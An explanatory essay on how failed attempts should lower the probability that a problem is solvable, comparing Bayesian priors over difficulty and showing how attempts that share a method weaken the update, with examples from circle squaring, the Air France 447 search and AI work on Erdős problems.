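# How failed attempts should change the probability that a problem is solvable when the attempts share methods

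## What a failed attempt can say about a problem

Failed attempts to solve a problem are evidence, sometimes strong and sometimes nearly worthless, about whether anyone can solve it. If ten able people fail with ten unrelated ideas, an onlooker has good reason to doubt that a solution exists, but if they all try the same idea, the onlooker may learn only that this idea does not work. Bayesian reasoning treats probabilities as degrees of belief and gives a rule for revising them when evidence comes in. Under that rule, how far the failures should lower the probability of a solution depends on how hard the problem looked beforehand and how much the attempts had in common.

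An old example is squaring the circle, the task of constructing a square with the same area as a given circle. In the sixth century the commentator Simplicius explained that people were still looking for a construction because nobody had yet found one or found that it was impossible. By 1701 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris had more or less decided that it was impossible. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, quotes a remark from its proceedings that geometers would long since have unanimously declared the task impossible if they had dared to rely on strong likelihood without a proof. This was a judgement of probability, presumably based in part on centuries of failure. It was correct for constructions with ruler and compass, as Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882.

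### The basic terms

An *attempt* is one bounded effort to solve a problem, with a result that people would recognise as success if it worked. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives an unusually clear example. Five AI systems attempted 68 open problems, taken from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each system had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Success meant a proof or disproof that passed a check in Lean, a computer language for verifying mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four systems solved none.

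A problem is *solvable* if some method can solve it within stated limits on effort, time and ability. The word means little until someone states those limits and the permitted tools. Lützen (2014) points out in *17th century arguments for the impossibility of the indefinite and the definite circle quadrature* that Greek mathematicians did square the circle, using special curves such as the spiral. Lindemann's result rules out doing it with ruler and compass. Whether a problem is solvable also depends on who is trying. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that if a later model fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, the failure presumably reflects weaker mathematical ability in the later model. "Unsolvable", in this sense, covers a problem whose solution would exceed the limits as well as one with no solution at all.

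The goal should also be stated, because it determines whether the problem is solvable. Attempts to square the circle with ruler and compass were bound to fail, but a proof in 1882 settled the question of whether it could be done. Adamczewski and Bloom partly avoid this difficulty by accepting either a proof or a disproof, although a conjecture could still be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case no amount of effort would settle it in Lean.

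A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that a problem is solvable thinks it four times as likely to be solvable as not. *Difficulty* is whatever determines the chance of success per unit of effort, or the total effort needed, if the problem is solvable. A *method family* is a group of attempts that rest on the same key idea or assumption, so they all fail if it is wrong.

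### Bayes' rule and ten failures

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Write S for "the problem is solvable", U for "the problem is unsolvable" and F for the failures that people have observed. P(S | F) stands for the probability of S given F. The rule then gives two equations:

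P(S | F) = P(F | S) × P(S) / P(F)

P(U | F) = P(F | U) × P(U) / P(F)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower gets rid of P(F), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

odds of S after the failures = odds of S before × P(F | S) / P(F | U)

If a problem is unsolvable, every attempt within the budget that defines "solvable" will fail, so P(F | U) equals 1 and drops out. That leaves only P(F | S) to estimate. This is the *likelihood of failure*, or how probable these failures would be if the problem were solvable. The smaller it is, the more the failures lower the odds of a solution. It can't exceed 1, so failures never raise those odds, but they may barely lower them. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the principle with a bus stop. If buses normally come often, half an hour without one is good evidence that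 the line is not running, but one minute is hardly any evidence.

Suppose that someone starts with a credence of 0.8 that a problem is solvable, and that ten people attempt it and fail. If the problem is solvable, each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, independent of the others, so the probability that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. The odds that the problem is solvable therefore fall from 4 to 4 × 0.107 = 0.43, and the credence falls to 0.43/1.43, or 0.30.

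| Failures | Likelihood of failure | Odds of "solvable" | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.04 |

Every failure takes the same fifth off the odds. It takes seven of them to make "unsolvable" the better bet.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each attempt had a 0.2 chance of success. If the chance were only 0.05, ten failures would leave the credence at 0.70. If it were 0.5, they would lower the credence to about 0.004. In practice nobody knows the chance, so a careful reasoner has to assign probabilities to a range of possible difficulties.

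The same arithmetic shows that many failures can be weak evidence if each attempt had little chance of success. Jacob counts more than three hundred papers on squaring the circle that reached the Paris Academy between 1686 and 1775, when it refused to examine any more. The paper that prompted the refusal came from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who claimed that the square root of a quantity is one eighth of it. Many other authors mistook an approximation for an exact value. Suppose, generously, that each paper would have had a one in ten thousand chance of success if the construction had been possible. The probability that all three hundred would fail is then 0.97, so their failure changes the odds less than a single failed attempt in the running example does.

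### Common difficulty and common method

Attempts on the same problem tend to fail together, even when the people making them have never heard of one another. One cause is that they all face the same difficulty. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, builds an economic model in which difficulty is the only link between attempts. A solver thinks up approaches, each of which is valid or flawed independently of the rest. A valid approach is a *workable method*, meaning that it can solve the problem given enough effort. Work on a valid approach succeeds at a random time, which is later on average for a harder problem, while work on a flawed approach never succeeds. A solver who has made no progress cannot tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard. But because the same difficulty affects every approach, failure on one is evidence about all of them. It can even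 raise the probability that an earlier approach was valid, because it suggests that the problem is hard, which would explain why the earlier approach had not yet worked. The best policy in Wu's model therefore includes going back to approaches that the solver had dropped.

The running example contains a link of this sort, although its attempts are "independent". Before anyone has tried, the chance that the first attempt will fail is 0.84, which is the sum of a 0.2 chance that the problem is unsolvable and a 0.64 chance that it is solvable but the attempt fails. After nine failures, the chance that the tenth attempt will fail has risen to 0.93. Each failure makes the next more likely because it raises the chance that the problem is unsolvable. The attempts are independent only if we assume that the problem is solvable with a known chance of success. Without that assumption, the failures are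 correlated, and that correlation is how an onlooker learns about the problem.

The other cause is a shared method. The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, shows how much searches that share a method can miss. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain how they later revised the map of where the wreck might lie. They multiplied the probability of each position by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule again, with "the wreck is here" in place of "the problem is solvable".

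In the search for Air France 447, Stone and colleagues gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash and the sensors a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships would detect at least one with probability 0.92. If they survived or failed together, the probability was 0.72. Dependence thus raises the chance of a miss from 0.08 to 0.28, which makes silence a much weaker reason to rule out an area. The analysts used a weighted average of 0.77, but because they doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map that assumed both had failed. In April 2011 a search team found the wreck in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators connected the one beacon they recovered to a fully charged battery and got no signal. The whole month of listening had depended on the same two beacons, so the searchers would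 have learned nothing more about the wreck's position by listening for longer. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) concedes that a single joint distribution over the state of the beacons and the position of the wreck would have been better than two separate maps.

We can separate the two causes by imagining that the difficulty is already known. In the running example, someone who learned that the problem was solvable, with a 0.2 chance per attempt, would expect the tenth attempt to fail with probability 0.8 whether or not the first nine had failed. With the beacons, however, even someone who knew that the wreck lay directly below would take one silent pass as a sign that the next would be silent too. Correlation that comes from a common method and remains once the difficulty is known is called *shared-method dependence*, and it is a reason to learn less from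 each further failure.

People who confuse the two causes can go wrong in either direction. Between 1742 and 1745, Ancelot, a member of a religious order, sent the Paris Academy ten successive papers on squaring the circle. According to Jacob, all ten contained the same error in slightly different forms, and the mathematician Jean d'Alembert wrote six reports rejecting them. In the running example, treating ten such papers as independent attempts would give a credence of 0.30. But ten attempts that succeed or fail together count as one, so the credence should be 0.76.

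The opposite mistake starts from a sound observation. Ten groups have tried ten really different methods, all ten are stuck, and a hopeful onlooker suspects a common cause and counts the ten failures as one. But the common cause may be that the problem is very hard or unsolvable, which is what the onlooker wanted to find out. Discounting for it leaves the credence at 0.76 when the example calls for 0.30. (How much of the blame should go to "hard" and how much to "unsolvable" depends on the prior over difficulty.)

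### Which failures belong in the count

All of this arithmetic assumes that people would have recognised a success. If they would notice only half of all successes, the chance of a recognised success in the running example drops from 0.2 to 0.1 per attempt, and ten apparent failures leave the credence at 0.58.

Solutions go unnoticed surprisingly often, even in mathematics. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI system on 700 Erdős problems that an online database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). It correctly addressed 13 of them, nine of which already had solutions in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of the nine, and the paper's writers seem not to have known that they had settled a question of Erdős's. A problem can also seem solved when it isn't. Another 50 of the system's answers were technically correct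 but dealt with a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Checking a proof's logic does not catch this error, so someone also has to check that the proof addresses the intended problem.

The count must also include attempts that nobody reported. If a problem is still unsolved, and a solution would have become known, then every unreported attempt failed. Ten unreported failures, as good and as independent as the ten reported ones, would lower the credence from 0.30 to 0.04. But a problem labelled "open" may never have been attempted. Feng and colleagues quote a description of the label in the Erdős database, where it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. They attribute the open status of the problems their system resolved to obscurity rather than difficulty. If nobody has seriously attempted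 a problem, there is no run of failures to update on.

Unreported failures also distort the chance of success used in the calculation. An onlooker will estimate that chance from the method's record on similar problems, which usually makes the method look more successful than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom, following a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, complain that AI companies announce successes but not failures, so that the announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". An onlooker who trusts such a record might give each attempt a 0.5 chance of success when the true figure is 0.05. Ten failures would then seem to almost rule out a solution, when they should lower the credence only from 0.80 to 0.70.

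## Priors over difficulty and what failures do to them

The running example assumed that each attempt on a solvable problem has a 0.2 chance of success. When that chance is unknown, failures are also evidence about it, since they may mean only that the problem is harder than people thought.

Suppose the chance of success per attempt on a solvable problem is either 0.35 or 0.05, with equal probability, so the average is still 0.2. The probability of ten failures in a row is 0.013 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, which averages to 0.31. The odds that the problem is solvable therefore fall from 4 to 1.22, and the credence falls to 0.55, compared with 0.30 when the chance was fixed at 0.2. The credence stays higher because ten failures nearly rule out the easier version of the problem but count much less against the harder one. For a given average chance, uncertainty about the true chance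 can only make a run of failures more probable, and so weaken the update.

Two levels of difficulty are too few for most purposes. A fuller prior spreads belief over the whole range of difficulty, and its shape can matter as much as the number of failures.

### An unknown chance of success per attempt

The usual way to spread belief over an unknown chance is a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive parameters, a and b, set the shape. The average chance is a/(a + b), and after n failures without a success it becomes

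a / (a + b + n)

This is the probability that the next attempt succeeds, given that the problem is solvable. We can think of a and b as counts of imaginary successes and failures before the first real attempt. Each real failure adds 1 to b, so someone who starts with large values of a and b needs many failures to change their estimate much.

If a and b are both 1, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, and the formula becomes 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession applied to failures. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, call the rule the oldest Bayesian account of induction after Bayes's own. In its usual form, if all n observed cases have a feature, the next will have it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten failed attempts, the eleventh therefore fails with probability 11/12.

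To keep the average chance in the running example at 0.2, we can take a = 1 and b = 4. If the problem is solvable, the first attempt fails with probability 4/5, the second with probability 5/6, and so on up to 13/14 for the tenth. Multiplying these fractions gives a probability of 4/14, or 0.29, that all ten fail. (Whenever a = 1, the probability of n failures is b/(b + n).) The credence that the problem is solvable falls to 0.53. In the original example, every failure cut the odds by a fifth. Here the first failure still does, but the eleventh cuts them by only a fifteenth, because by then the reasoner expects attempts to fail even if the problem is solvable. It takes thirteen failures, rather than seven, to make the problem more likely unsolvable than solvable.

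The flat prior behind Laplace's rule gives a likelihood of failure of 1/11 and a credence of 0.27. The average chance of success under this prior is 0.5 per attempt, but a chance fixed at 0.5 would have left a much lower credence of 0.004.

#### Cutting the same effort into different attempts

These formulas count attempts, but research does not always divide into countable attempts. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and uses Laplace's rule to put the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Dividing the decade into N trials gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), although the evidence is the same for every N.

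The seismologists disagree because they started with different beliefs. With a flat prior over the chance of an earthquake per decade, the probability of a quiet first decade is 1/2, while with a flat prior over the chance per year, it is 1/11.

The effect is far worse for a credence that a problem is solvable. Suppose the ten failures in the running example were ten person-years of work. Under Laplace's rule, the resulting credence is 0.27. If we count the same work as 120 person-months, the likelihood of failure is 1/121 and the resulting credence is 0.03.

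Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior that does not depend on the unit of time. They treat successes as events that arrive at some unknown rate λ, and show that only a prior proportional to 1/λ stays the same when the unit changes. This prior does not add up to a finite total, which does no harm after at least one success. With no successes, however, the formula absurdly implies that success will never come. For that case they apply Laplace's rule to finer and finer slices and take the limit. If people have worked for a time T without success, the probability that a further time t also brings none is then

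(1 + t/T)⁻¹

so there is an even chance of success by the time the total effort has doubled. A second derivation, from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction (a theory of prediction that favours short computer programs), leads to the same rule.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule makes low rates artificially unlikely, so it gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also acknowledge that it cannot show whether success is possible. With N slices, the likelihood of failure in all of them is 1/(N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows, so anyone who had given "unsolvable" even a little probability would end up certain of it. The rule therefore applies only if one already assumes that the problem can be solved.

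Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, repairs the Beta prior in another way. Davidson estimates when researchers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and treats each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed trial. With one-year trials, Laplace's rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within the field's first ten years, compared with 83% for two-year trials and 99% for monthly trials. Davidson objects that these figures depend on the length of a trial and that the rule is too optimistic, since ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year.

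The remedy for both is to choose the first trial's probability of success based on similar past projects. In a made-up example, Davidson supposes that researchers solve a quarter of hard problems in computer science within 20 years. With a = 1, that requires b = 60 and a first-trial probability of 1/61. If we count in months and keep the 20-year chance at a quarter, b becomes 720. There are twelve times as many trials, each with about a twelfth of the chance, and every forecast stays the same. In the running example, a 0.2 chance of success in the first year gives b = 4 in years or b = 48 in months. The probability of ten years of failure is then 4/14 or 48/168, which are equal.

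So the time-slicing objection rules out the flat prior but not other Beta priors. People need to settle the chance of success over a definite amount of effort.

The starting estimate can then matter more than the failures. Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability is 1/300, and 64 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only to 1/364. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. Someone who starts at 1/300 is pessimistic about next year mainly because the project always looked hard, whereas the pessimism under Laplace's rule comes entirely from the failures. Davidson concludes that decades of failure are a good reason to doubt a confident forecast of early success, but cannot by themselves justify a very low probability of it.

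A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability bears on all the later ones. The first part of this objection is easy to answer. When a = 1, b is the median number of trials that a solvable problem will need, so we can ask how much total effort would give an even chance of success without mentioning a first trial.

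The second, more serious complaint is that a constant but unknown chance makes the first attempt the most promising one, whereas researchers often have to finish several steps before they have any chance at all. Davidson tries models in which AGI requires several achievements, so the yearly chance of success starts very low, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. If we hold the chance of success over the first century fixed, these models come within a factor of two of the simple one after about 35 to 50 years. Early failures in a project with many steps are therefore weaker evidence than a Beta prior implies.

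### An unknown amount of effort

We can also ask directly how much effort a problem needs. In a 2014 essay on choosing between research problems, Owen Cotton-Barratt assumes that people solve a problem completely once they have spent a threshold amount of resources, D, and make no progress that counts before then. If they have spent z without success, they learn that D is greater than z. The update removes all the probability below z and scales up the rest.

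#### No idea of the scale

Someone may have no idea whether to measure D in days or in centuries. Cotton-Barratt argues that such a person needs a prior that looks the same at every scale, which means a power law. After effort z without success, their beliefs about D follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that D exceeds some larger amount x is (z/x)^α. The parameter α sets how quickly the probability falls away, with a small α leaving more of it on enormous efforts. The chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is

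α / z

and the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds is 1 − 2^(−α). If α is 1, that is 0.5, the same result as Sevilla and Erdil's rule. If α is 0.5, it is 0.29.

Neither figure depends on z. However long people have failed, someone with a Pareto prior who is sure that the problem is solvable gives the next doubling of effort the same chance of success as they gave the last one. The failures matter only because each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before.

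Cotton-Barratt takes this prior from Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who proposed it for AGI. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they wanted to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much work remained, not when AGI would arrive. This restriction is sensible because a Pareto prior always leaves a real chance of success in the next minute, and many problems, such as commercial fusion power, are clearly not that close to being solved.

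The prior is also unreasonable near the start of a project. Davidson points out that it gives the second year of work, after one failed year, the same chance of success as the next thirty years after thirty failed ones. But people usually have stronger reasons for pessimism before the first year ends than a single year of failure provides. Those reasons matter less after a very long run of failures, and Davidson finds that every Beta prior comes to behave like a Pareto prior with α equal to a. In the running example with a = 1 and b = 4, the chance that the next doubling succeeds, if the problem is solvable, is 0.17 after one failure, 0.42 after ten and 0.49 after a hundred.

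Cotton-Barratt sees no way to derive α from first principles and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. That sample would leave out open problems, which probably include the hardest ones, so it would make extremely difficult problems look too rare. Records of both settled and open mathematical conjectures avoid this particular bias.

#### A largest plausible effort

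If someone can name a largest plausible effort y, Cotton-Barratt proposes a log-uniform prior. It treats every doubling of effort between a smallest plausible value x and y as equally likely to contain D. After effort z without success, the chance that one more unit succeeds is

1 / (z ln(y/z))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is ln 2/ln(y/z), as long as the doubling stays within y. The table gives some values for y = 1,000 units of effort, for a problem that is certainly solvable.

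| Effort so far | Next doubling succeeds: Pareto, α = 1 | Pareto, α = 0.5 | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Under the log-uniform prior, failure raises the probability that the next doubling of effort will succeed, because the prior has an upper bound. Someone who is certain that 1,000 units are enough, and has spent 500 without success, has to conclude that the next 500 will solve the problem. A real researcher would probably start to doubt the bound instead.

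Cotton-Barratt offers the log-uniform prior as a rough approximation to a smoother curve, usually within about a factor of two of it in the middle of the range. It suits problems for which nobody would put more than about 30% probability on any tenfold range of difficulty, so it has to span more than three powers of ten. It fits badly if part of the job is routine work of a known size, because D cannot then be small. It also fits badly if there is a slow but sure method, such as checking every case, because much of the probability then belongs at the amount of work that method takes.

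When people do know a bound, though, a Beta prior can be worse. Davidson imagines someone who is sure that AGI will take at least 10²⁰ computing operations and 90% confident that it will take no more than 10⁴⁰. If each power of ten counts as one trial and a = 1, the Beta prior makes success more likely than not within the first three of those twenty powers. Its tail is so long that keeping 90% of the probability below the upper limit requires putting most of it near the lower limit. Davidson recommends a log-uniform prior for this case.

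### A finite list of methods

Sometimes people have a list of methods they can cross off one by one. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) uses a lost letter to study this kind of search. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. If the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. The owner opens one drawer after another and finds nothing.

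Write n for the number of drawers, i for the number already searched, and L₀ for the initial probability that the letter is in the desk. If it is there, the first i drawers will all be empty with probability (n − i)/n. If it is elsewhere, they are certain to be empty. Bayes' rule then gives the probability L that the letter is in the desk after all, and the probability S that it is in the next drawer:

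L = (n − i)L₀ / (n − iL₀)

S = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

With eight drawers and L₀ = 0.8, L falls from 0.80 to 0.33 after seven empty drawers, while S rises from 0.10 to 0.33. The two are equal at that point because only one drawer is left.

The reason is easier to see if two locked drawers replace "somewhere else". The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, of which the owner can open eight. After seven failures, three drawers remain, one that the owner can open and two that are locked, and each has a one in three chance of holding the letter. If the drawers are methods for solving a problem, a researcher who has ruled out seven of eight is right to be less hopeful of solving the problem than at the start, and to think that the last method has a better chance than the first one had.

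A searcher might instead forget which drawers are empty and keep choosing at random among all eight. Falk and colleagues compare this to a drunk man at his door who cannot set aside the keys that have failed. If the letter is in the desk, each try has a one in eight chance of finding it, so this is the fixed-chance model of the running example with 0.125 in place of 0.2. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk is still 0.61, but the chance that the next try finds it has dropped from 0.10 to 0.08. Repeated searches of the same drawers rule out less, and the next try does not become more promising because the number of drawers to choose from never shrinks.

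#### What people get wrong

Falk and colleagues gave questions of this kind to 61 people, 36 of them psychology students at the University of Massachusetts and 25 in their last years of high school. Each person answered one question about the desk and one about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. One of the two questions asked for the overall chance, and the other asked about the next drawer or the next five minutes. Some versions asked for numbers, and others asked only whether the chance went up, went down or stayed the same.

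Thirty-five people realised that overall hope should fall, and 27 that hope for the next step should rise. Only 12 got both directions right, and nobody gave a correct set of numbers. In 81 of the 122 answers, people assumed that some probability stays constant throughout the search. In 43 of those, it was the overall chance. As one participant put it, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" In the other 38, it was the chance for each drawer, so every empty drawer took 10 percentage points off the total.

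| Empty drawers | Next drawer, correct | In the desk, correct | In the desk, if the overall chance stays constant | In the desk, if the chance per drawer stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

People who make the first mistake learn nothing about the problem from failure, and those who make the second give up too early. Falk and colleagues suspect that people think of the probability as a property of the desk, when it describes what the searcher knows. Some participants also seemed to misapply a lesson from introductory statistics, that earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones. One compared the desk to a lottery in which earlier draws make no difference.

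A picture of the desk with two locked drawers helped a good deal. In one group of 54 people, 18 gave correct numbers. In another group of 109, 44% gave the correct overall chance and 67% gave the correct chance for the next drawer. But none of these 163 people then solved the equivalent bus problem. This suggests that intuition is a poor substitute for calculation, even when people have every number they need. The participants were students answering short puzzles, however, so the experiment does not show how scientists judge problems they know well.

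#### Three conditions on the list

The chance that the next attempt succeeds rises with each failure only if the methods look equally promising. Researchers usually try their best idea first. Suppose the first method has a 0.4 chance of working, the second 0.2, the third 0.1, and so on. After the first failure, the second method's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.33, which is still lower than the first method's 0.4. After the second failure, the third method's chance is 0.25, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls along with the chance that the problem is solvable.

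The calculation also assumes that one look is enough to rule out a drawer. Falk and colleagues mention the more realistic case in which a searcher may overlook the letter. If the owner has an even chance of noticing the letter in the right drawer and searches all eight without finding it, the probability that it is in the desk is still 0.67, compared with zero after a perfect search. Similarly, a failed attempt does not rule out a method, because the method may have needed more effort than anyone gave it.

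Finally, the list has to contain every method that counts. The two locked drawers stand for "no listed method works", which is true if the problem is unsolvable but also if solving it takes an idea nobody has had yet. Ruling out the whole list makes both possibilities more likely, and the arithmetic gives no way to tell them apart.

### Setting some probability aside for "unsolvable"

In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. As bust after bust turns out to be empty, he stays sure, and his hope for the next bust rises to certainty. Falk and colleagues use the story to show that when L₀ is 1, no number of failures can change the overall hope. The same is true of Beta, Pareto and log-uniform priors that give zero probability to the problem being unsolvable. Laplace's rule, for instance, assumes a uniform prior over chances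 of success from 0 to 1, so a chance of exactly 0 has zero probability, and no number of failures can raise it.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an online explanation of the rule, suggests giving "always" and "never" extra prior weight. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a version of the rule that allows for this. The running example gives "unsolvable" a prior probability of 0.2, and any prior over difficulty can include such a weight.

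Cotton-Barratt notes that a Pareto prior implies that the problem is certainly solvable, though some problems will turn out to be impossible. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt adds a factor p, the probability that people will succeed before effort reaches the upper bound y. In the log-uniform model, the chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is then p/(z ln(y/z)), where z is the effort so far. For a perpetual motion machine, p is so small that the other terms don't matter. If p is 1/2 and y is a thousand times z, p/ln(y/z) is about 1/15, and the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds is about 0.05.

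But p has to fall as failures mount, and the hope function gives the size of the fall. Suppose the range from x to y covers eight powers of ten, all equally likely to contain D, and p starts at 0.8. Each power of ten then corresponds to a drawer in the desk. After seven drawers without success, p is 0.33, and so is the chance that the eighth will bring a solution. Unlike in the desk, each drawer takes ten times as much effort to search as the one before, so the chance of success per unit of effort keeps falling even though the chance per drawer rises.

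How much failed attempts raise the probability that a problem is unsolvable depends on how early people expected success. Davidson illustrates this for AGI, starting with a 20% probability that it is impossible. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 1,000, 64 years of failure raise that probability only to 21%. If the chance was 1 in 10, they raise it to 67%. Davidson finds the 67% implausible and takes it as a reason to reject such an optimistic starting estimate. This reasoning would be circular if the failures were the only evidence, but it is reasonable here because humans have general intelligence, which is separate evidence that it is possible. Open conjectures in mathematics often lack such evidence.

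### Ten failures under each prior

The priors look more alike if we state them all as beliefs about the total effort a problem needs. A chance of success per attempt, for instance, implies a distribution over how many attempts the problem will need. For every prior, the likelihood of ten failures is then the probability, before anyone has tried, that a solvable problem needs more than ten attempts.

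In every row of the table below except the last, the first attempt has a 0.2 chance of success if the problem is solvable. For the Pareto and log-uniform priors, one attempt is one unit of effort. The final column is the new credence multiplied by the chance that ten more attempts would solve the problem if it is solvable.

| Prior | Assumption that drives the result | Likelihood of failure | Credence after ten failures | Chance that ten more attempts succeed |
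|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance of 0.2 | The difficulty is known | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 4 | The chance may be far below 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | Each doubling of effort has an even chance | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | Enormous efforts are more likely | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Log-uniform up to 1,000 attempts | Every doubling up to the limit is equally likely | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
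| List of 5 methods | The list is complete and one try settles each method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List of 20 methods | As above, but half the list is untried | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A list of five methods runs out after five failures, so ten failures on it must include repeats. With twenty methods, the first attempt has only a 0.05 chance of succeeding if the problem is solvable.

In the log-uniform row, a problem counts as solvable only if 1,000 attempts would be enough. The fixed-chance, Beta and Pareto rows have no such limit, but adding it, with the initial credence still at 0.8, would change their credences by no more than 0.02. The results depend much more on how the probability is spread below the limit. Ten failures rule out efforts of less than ten attempts. The Pareto prior with α = 1 puts most of its probability there, whereas the log-uniform prior puts more than half between ten and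 1,000 attempts.

The same spread makes someone with the log-uniform prior more confident that the problem is solvable, but less confident that it will be solved soon. They still have a credence of 0.68 that it is solvable, but only 0.10 that ten more attempts will solve it. For someone who assumes a fixed chance of success, the figures are 0.30 and 0.27.

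## How shared methods weaken the update

A prior over a problem's difficulty doesn't account for what the attempts had in common, which can matter just as much. In the running example, each attempt on a solvable problem has a 0.2 chance of success. After ten failures, the credence that the problem is solvable is 0.30 if the attempts used unrelated methods, but 0.67 if they could all have relied on the same bad idea.

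### The family formula

Suppose people have tried m method families and made k attempts in each. If the problem is solvable, each family is workable with probability v, independently of the others. Each attempt in a workable family succeeds with probability p, again independently, and attempts in an unworkable family never succeed.

All k attempts in a family can fail in two ways. The family may be unworkable, which has probability 1 − v, and then they were bound to fail. Or the family may be workable and every attempt fails anyway, which has probability v(1 − p)^k. We add these to get the chance that one family produces only failures, and multiply across the m families to get the likelihood of failure:

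P(F | S) = (1 − v + v(1 − p)^k)^m

The search for Air France 447 fits this formula with a single family if the two beacons survived or failed together. Here v = 0.8 is the chance that the beacons survived, and p = 0.9 is the chance that one pass over the wreck would detect them if they had. A second pass would have lowered the chance of hearing nothing only from 0.28 to 0.208, and more passes could not have lowered it below 0.2, the chance that both beacons had failed.

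For the running example, take v = 0.5 and p = 0.4, so each attempt still has a 0.2 chance of success before anyone has tried. The table shows how ten failures change the credence, depending on how many families they are spread across. The last column gives the credence after an unlimited number of further failures in the same families.

| Families | Attempts in each | Likelihood of failure | Credence after ten failures | Lowest possible credence |
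|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.145 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.290 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.503 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The likelihood of failure has a lower limit because (1 − p)^k shrinks towards zero as attempts accumulate, while 1 − v stays the same. That limit is (1 − v)^m, the probability that a solvable problem has no workable method among the families tried. With one family, the limit is 1 − v, so in the running example the odds can never fall below 4 × 0.5 = 2. Ten failures have already brought them to 2.01, so further failures can lower them by only about 0.01.

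The limit depends only on v, so two people who agree that each attempt had a 0.2 chance of success can still reach different results. Someone who was sure that the single family was workable (v = 1, p = 0.2) ends up at 0.30, as if the attempts had been unrelated. Someone who gave the family only a 0.2 chance of being workable, but was sure that a workable family would succeed at the first try (v = 0.2, p = 1), ends up at 0.76 after one failure. Further failures don't change that figure because the attempts succeed or fail together, like Ancelot's ten papers with the same error.

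#### Breadth and depth

The number of families, m, measures the breadth of the search, and the number of attempts in each, k, measures its depth. If all the families look equally promising, spreading a fixed number of attempts over more of them always makes a run of failures less probable, and so more informative. For example, if nine people try one method and a tenth tries another, ten failures leave the credence at 0.62, compared with 0.67 if all ten try the same method.

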